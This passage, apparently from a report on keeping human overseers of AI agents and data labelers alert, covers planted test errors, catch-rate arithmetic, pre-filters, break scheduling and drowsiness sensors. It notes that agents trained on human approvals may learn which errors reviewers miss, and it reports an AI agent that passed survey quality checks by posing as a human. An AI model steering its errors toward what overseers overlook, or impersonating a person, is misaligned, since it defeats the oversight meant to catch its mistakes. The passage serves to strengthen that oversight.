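Reviewers also get used to a fixed set of errors. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, catch rates rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell whether officers had become more skilled or had learned to recognize the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. The US Transportation Security Administration has the same problem with testers who pose as smugglers. According to its page *Covert Testing*, once officers start to discover the testers' methods consistently, the testers have to devise harder ones.

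Even fresh and realistic planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, because the real errors that reach a reviewer have got past the agent's own checks and any automatic tests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI models may also learn which failures people are likely to notice. If developers train an agent on human approvals, its remaining errors may be the ones that reviewers tend to miss. The employer can partly correct for this by planting errors that reviewers have missed before.

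An agent supervisor who gets one planted request among 100 loses almost no time. A labeler who spends 90 seconds on each pair and gets 5% test pairs judges 16 of them in an eight-hour day. They take her 24 minutes a day, and she reaches 96 test pairs in six days. A single planted error in a long plan might take 20 minutes to review and longer to invent, and a reviewer who gets one a week would need almost two years to reach 96.

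Planting errors also makes errors more common, which probably raises the catch rate that the employer is trying to measure. If one real request in a thousand is dangerous and the employer adds one planted danger per 100, reviewers see about 11 times as many dangers. The higher catch rate is good for safety as long as the planting continues, but the employer can't assume it will last after the planting stops.

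A planted error must never end up in real use. A coding tool can show a dangerous command that never runs, as in Anthropic's trial, then show the original request and ask for a real decision. Planted bugs in code are riskier, because another developer or the agent might copy the faulty line into a second file before anyone removes it. The employer should keep these bugs in a separate copy of the code and automatically block that copy from release. Labeling companies also need to remove test items from the training data.

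### When an AI takes the test

A labeler can paste a test item into a chatbot and submit the chatbot's answer. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that filled in surveys as if it were a person. The agent passed standard quality checks in 99.8% of 6,000 trials. The checks included following instructions, solving logic puzzles and answering questions designed to expose a machine.

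These were surveys rather than labeling tasks, and the result doesn't show how often people cheat this way. If someone has worked on a labeling platform for months, the platform can also compare her devices, working hours and typing with her past behaviour, which is harder to fake than a single set of answers. But a correct answer to an attention check is no longer good evidence that a human was paying attention.

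This is a serious problem for preference labels, because the developer is paying for human opinions. The golden questions with the clearest right answers are probably the ones a chatbot answers best, so a labeler who hands all her work to a chatbot could score higher than an honest colleague while contributing no human judgment. A webcam wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because she can sit at the screen and look at both answers while she copies them into the chatbot.

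In agent supervision, the developer mainly wants someone or something to catch the errors. If a supervisor catches more planted errors by checking commands with a second AI model, her employer may be happy with that. But the catch rate then measures the supervisor and the model together, so it doesn't show whether she would notice errors that the model misses. To find out, the employer can run the same model alone on the planted errors and count how many of its misses she caught.

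### Asking for less attention

If supervisors miss planted errors because they get too many requests, the simplest remedy is to send fewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource that each request depletes. In its model, asking the reviewer about every action is less safe than asking about only some. This result comes from a model, not a trial with people, but it is consistent with the lower rejection rate that Anthropic found among testers who had already seen many prompts.

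An automatic first review can reduce the number of requests a supervisor sees and raise the share that are dangerous. Suppose there are 1,000 requests, one of them dangerous, and a filter passes on 90% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones. The supervisor now sees about 51 requests, and the share that are dangerous rises from 0.1% to almost 2%. But the filter lets one dangerous request in ten go ahead without her. If she used to catch half of all dangerous requests, she must now catch at least 56% of those that reach her (0.5 / 0.9) for the change to be worthwhile. That seems likely given the low-prevalence effect and her smaller workload, and the employer can check by planting errors.

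Reviewing a plan also replaces many small decisions with one larger one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent platforms that are moving beyond approving or rejecting single actions. Some let people review the plan beforehand, change a proposed action or redirect the agent partway through, and mark actions that can't be undone. But an agent may depart from its plan, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. The tool should therefore stop the agent if it tries something outside the approved plan.

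Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also propose that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together, so the reviewer can judge related actions as a whole. This suits edits to code, which are easy to reverse, but not actions like sending an email or deleting a database. For those, they suggest fixed limits on what the agent may do without permission, and in some cases a second reviewer.

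For the working day, the paper proposes compulsory breaks, dividing long tasks between several people, and alternating between work with and without AI, partly so that reviewers keep the skills they need to judge the AI's output. It also recommends that employers drop output targets that discourage careful checking, and that they keep people from approving work they benefit from. The paper bases these proposals on earlier research and does not test them as a package.

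Studies of airport security officers give some evidence on how long people should review without a break. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which officers' detection of inserted threats declined after ten minutes when the workload was high. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, officers usually changed position about every 20 minutes. Neither figure applies directly to AI overseers, and the English mammography experts showed no such decline. An employer can find the right length for its own review periods by planting errors throughout the shift and comparing the team's catch rates in each hour.

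Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi list some measures that demand more attention, such as making a reviewer state what assumption her approval rests on, but they acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them think harder. Extra obstacles also don't always work. In earlier experiments cited by Becker and colleagues, making people wait before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect.

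### Warnings before the errors add up

Planted errors are too infrequent to show that a particular reviewer is getting tired this afternoon. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, but a single miss is weak evidence. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of planted errors when she is fresh and 50% when she is tired, and that she is tired 10% of the time. After a miss, the probability that she is tired is

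(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 22%.

Most breaks would therefore go to people who weren't tired. And with one planted error a day, most hours when someone was tired would contain no planted error.

A sensor could still be useful, at least against sleepiness. On a night shift, a drowsiness camera might detect a supervisor's drooping eyelids hours before her next planted error.

The employer could also use the alarm to decide when to plant an error. If the camera flags a supervisor, the tool can show her a planted request within a few minutes, and show other planted requests at random times for comparison. The employer could then check sooner whether the readings predict misses, because it wouldn't have to wait for a planted error to coincide with an alarm. It would have to keep these results out of individual catch rates, because someone whose glasses cause frequent false alarms would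 otherwise be scored on more tests than her colleagues.
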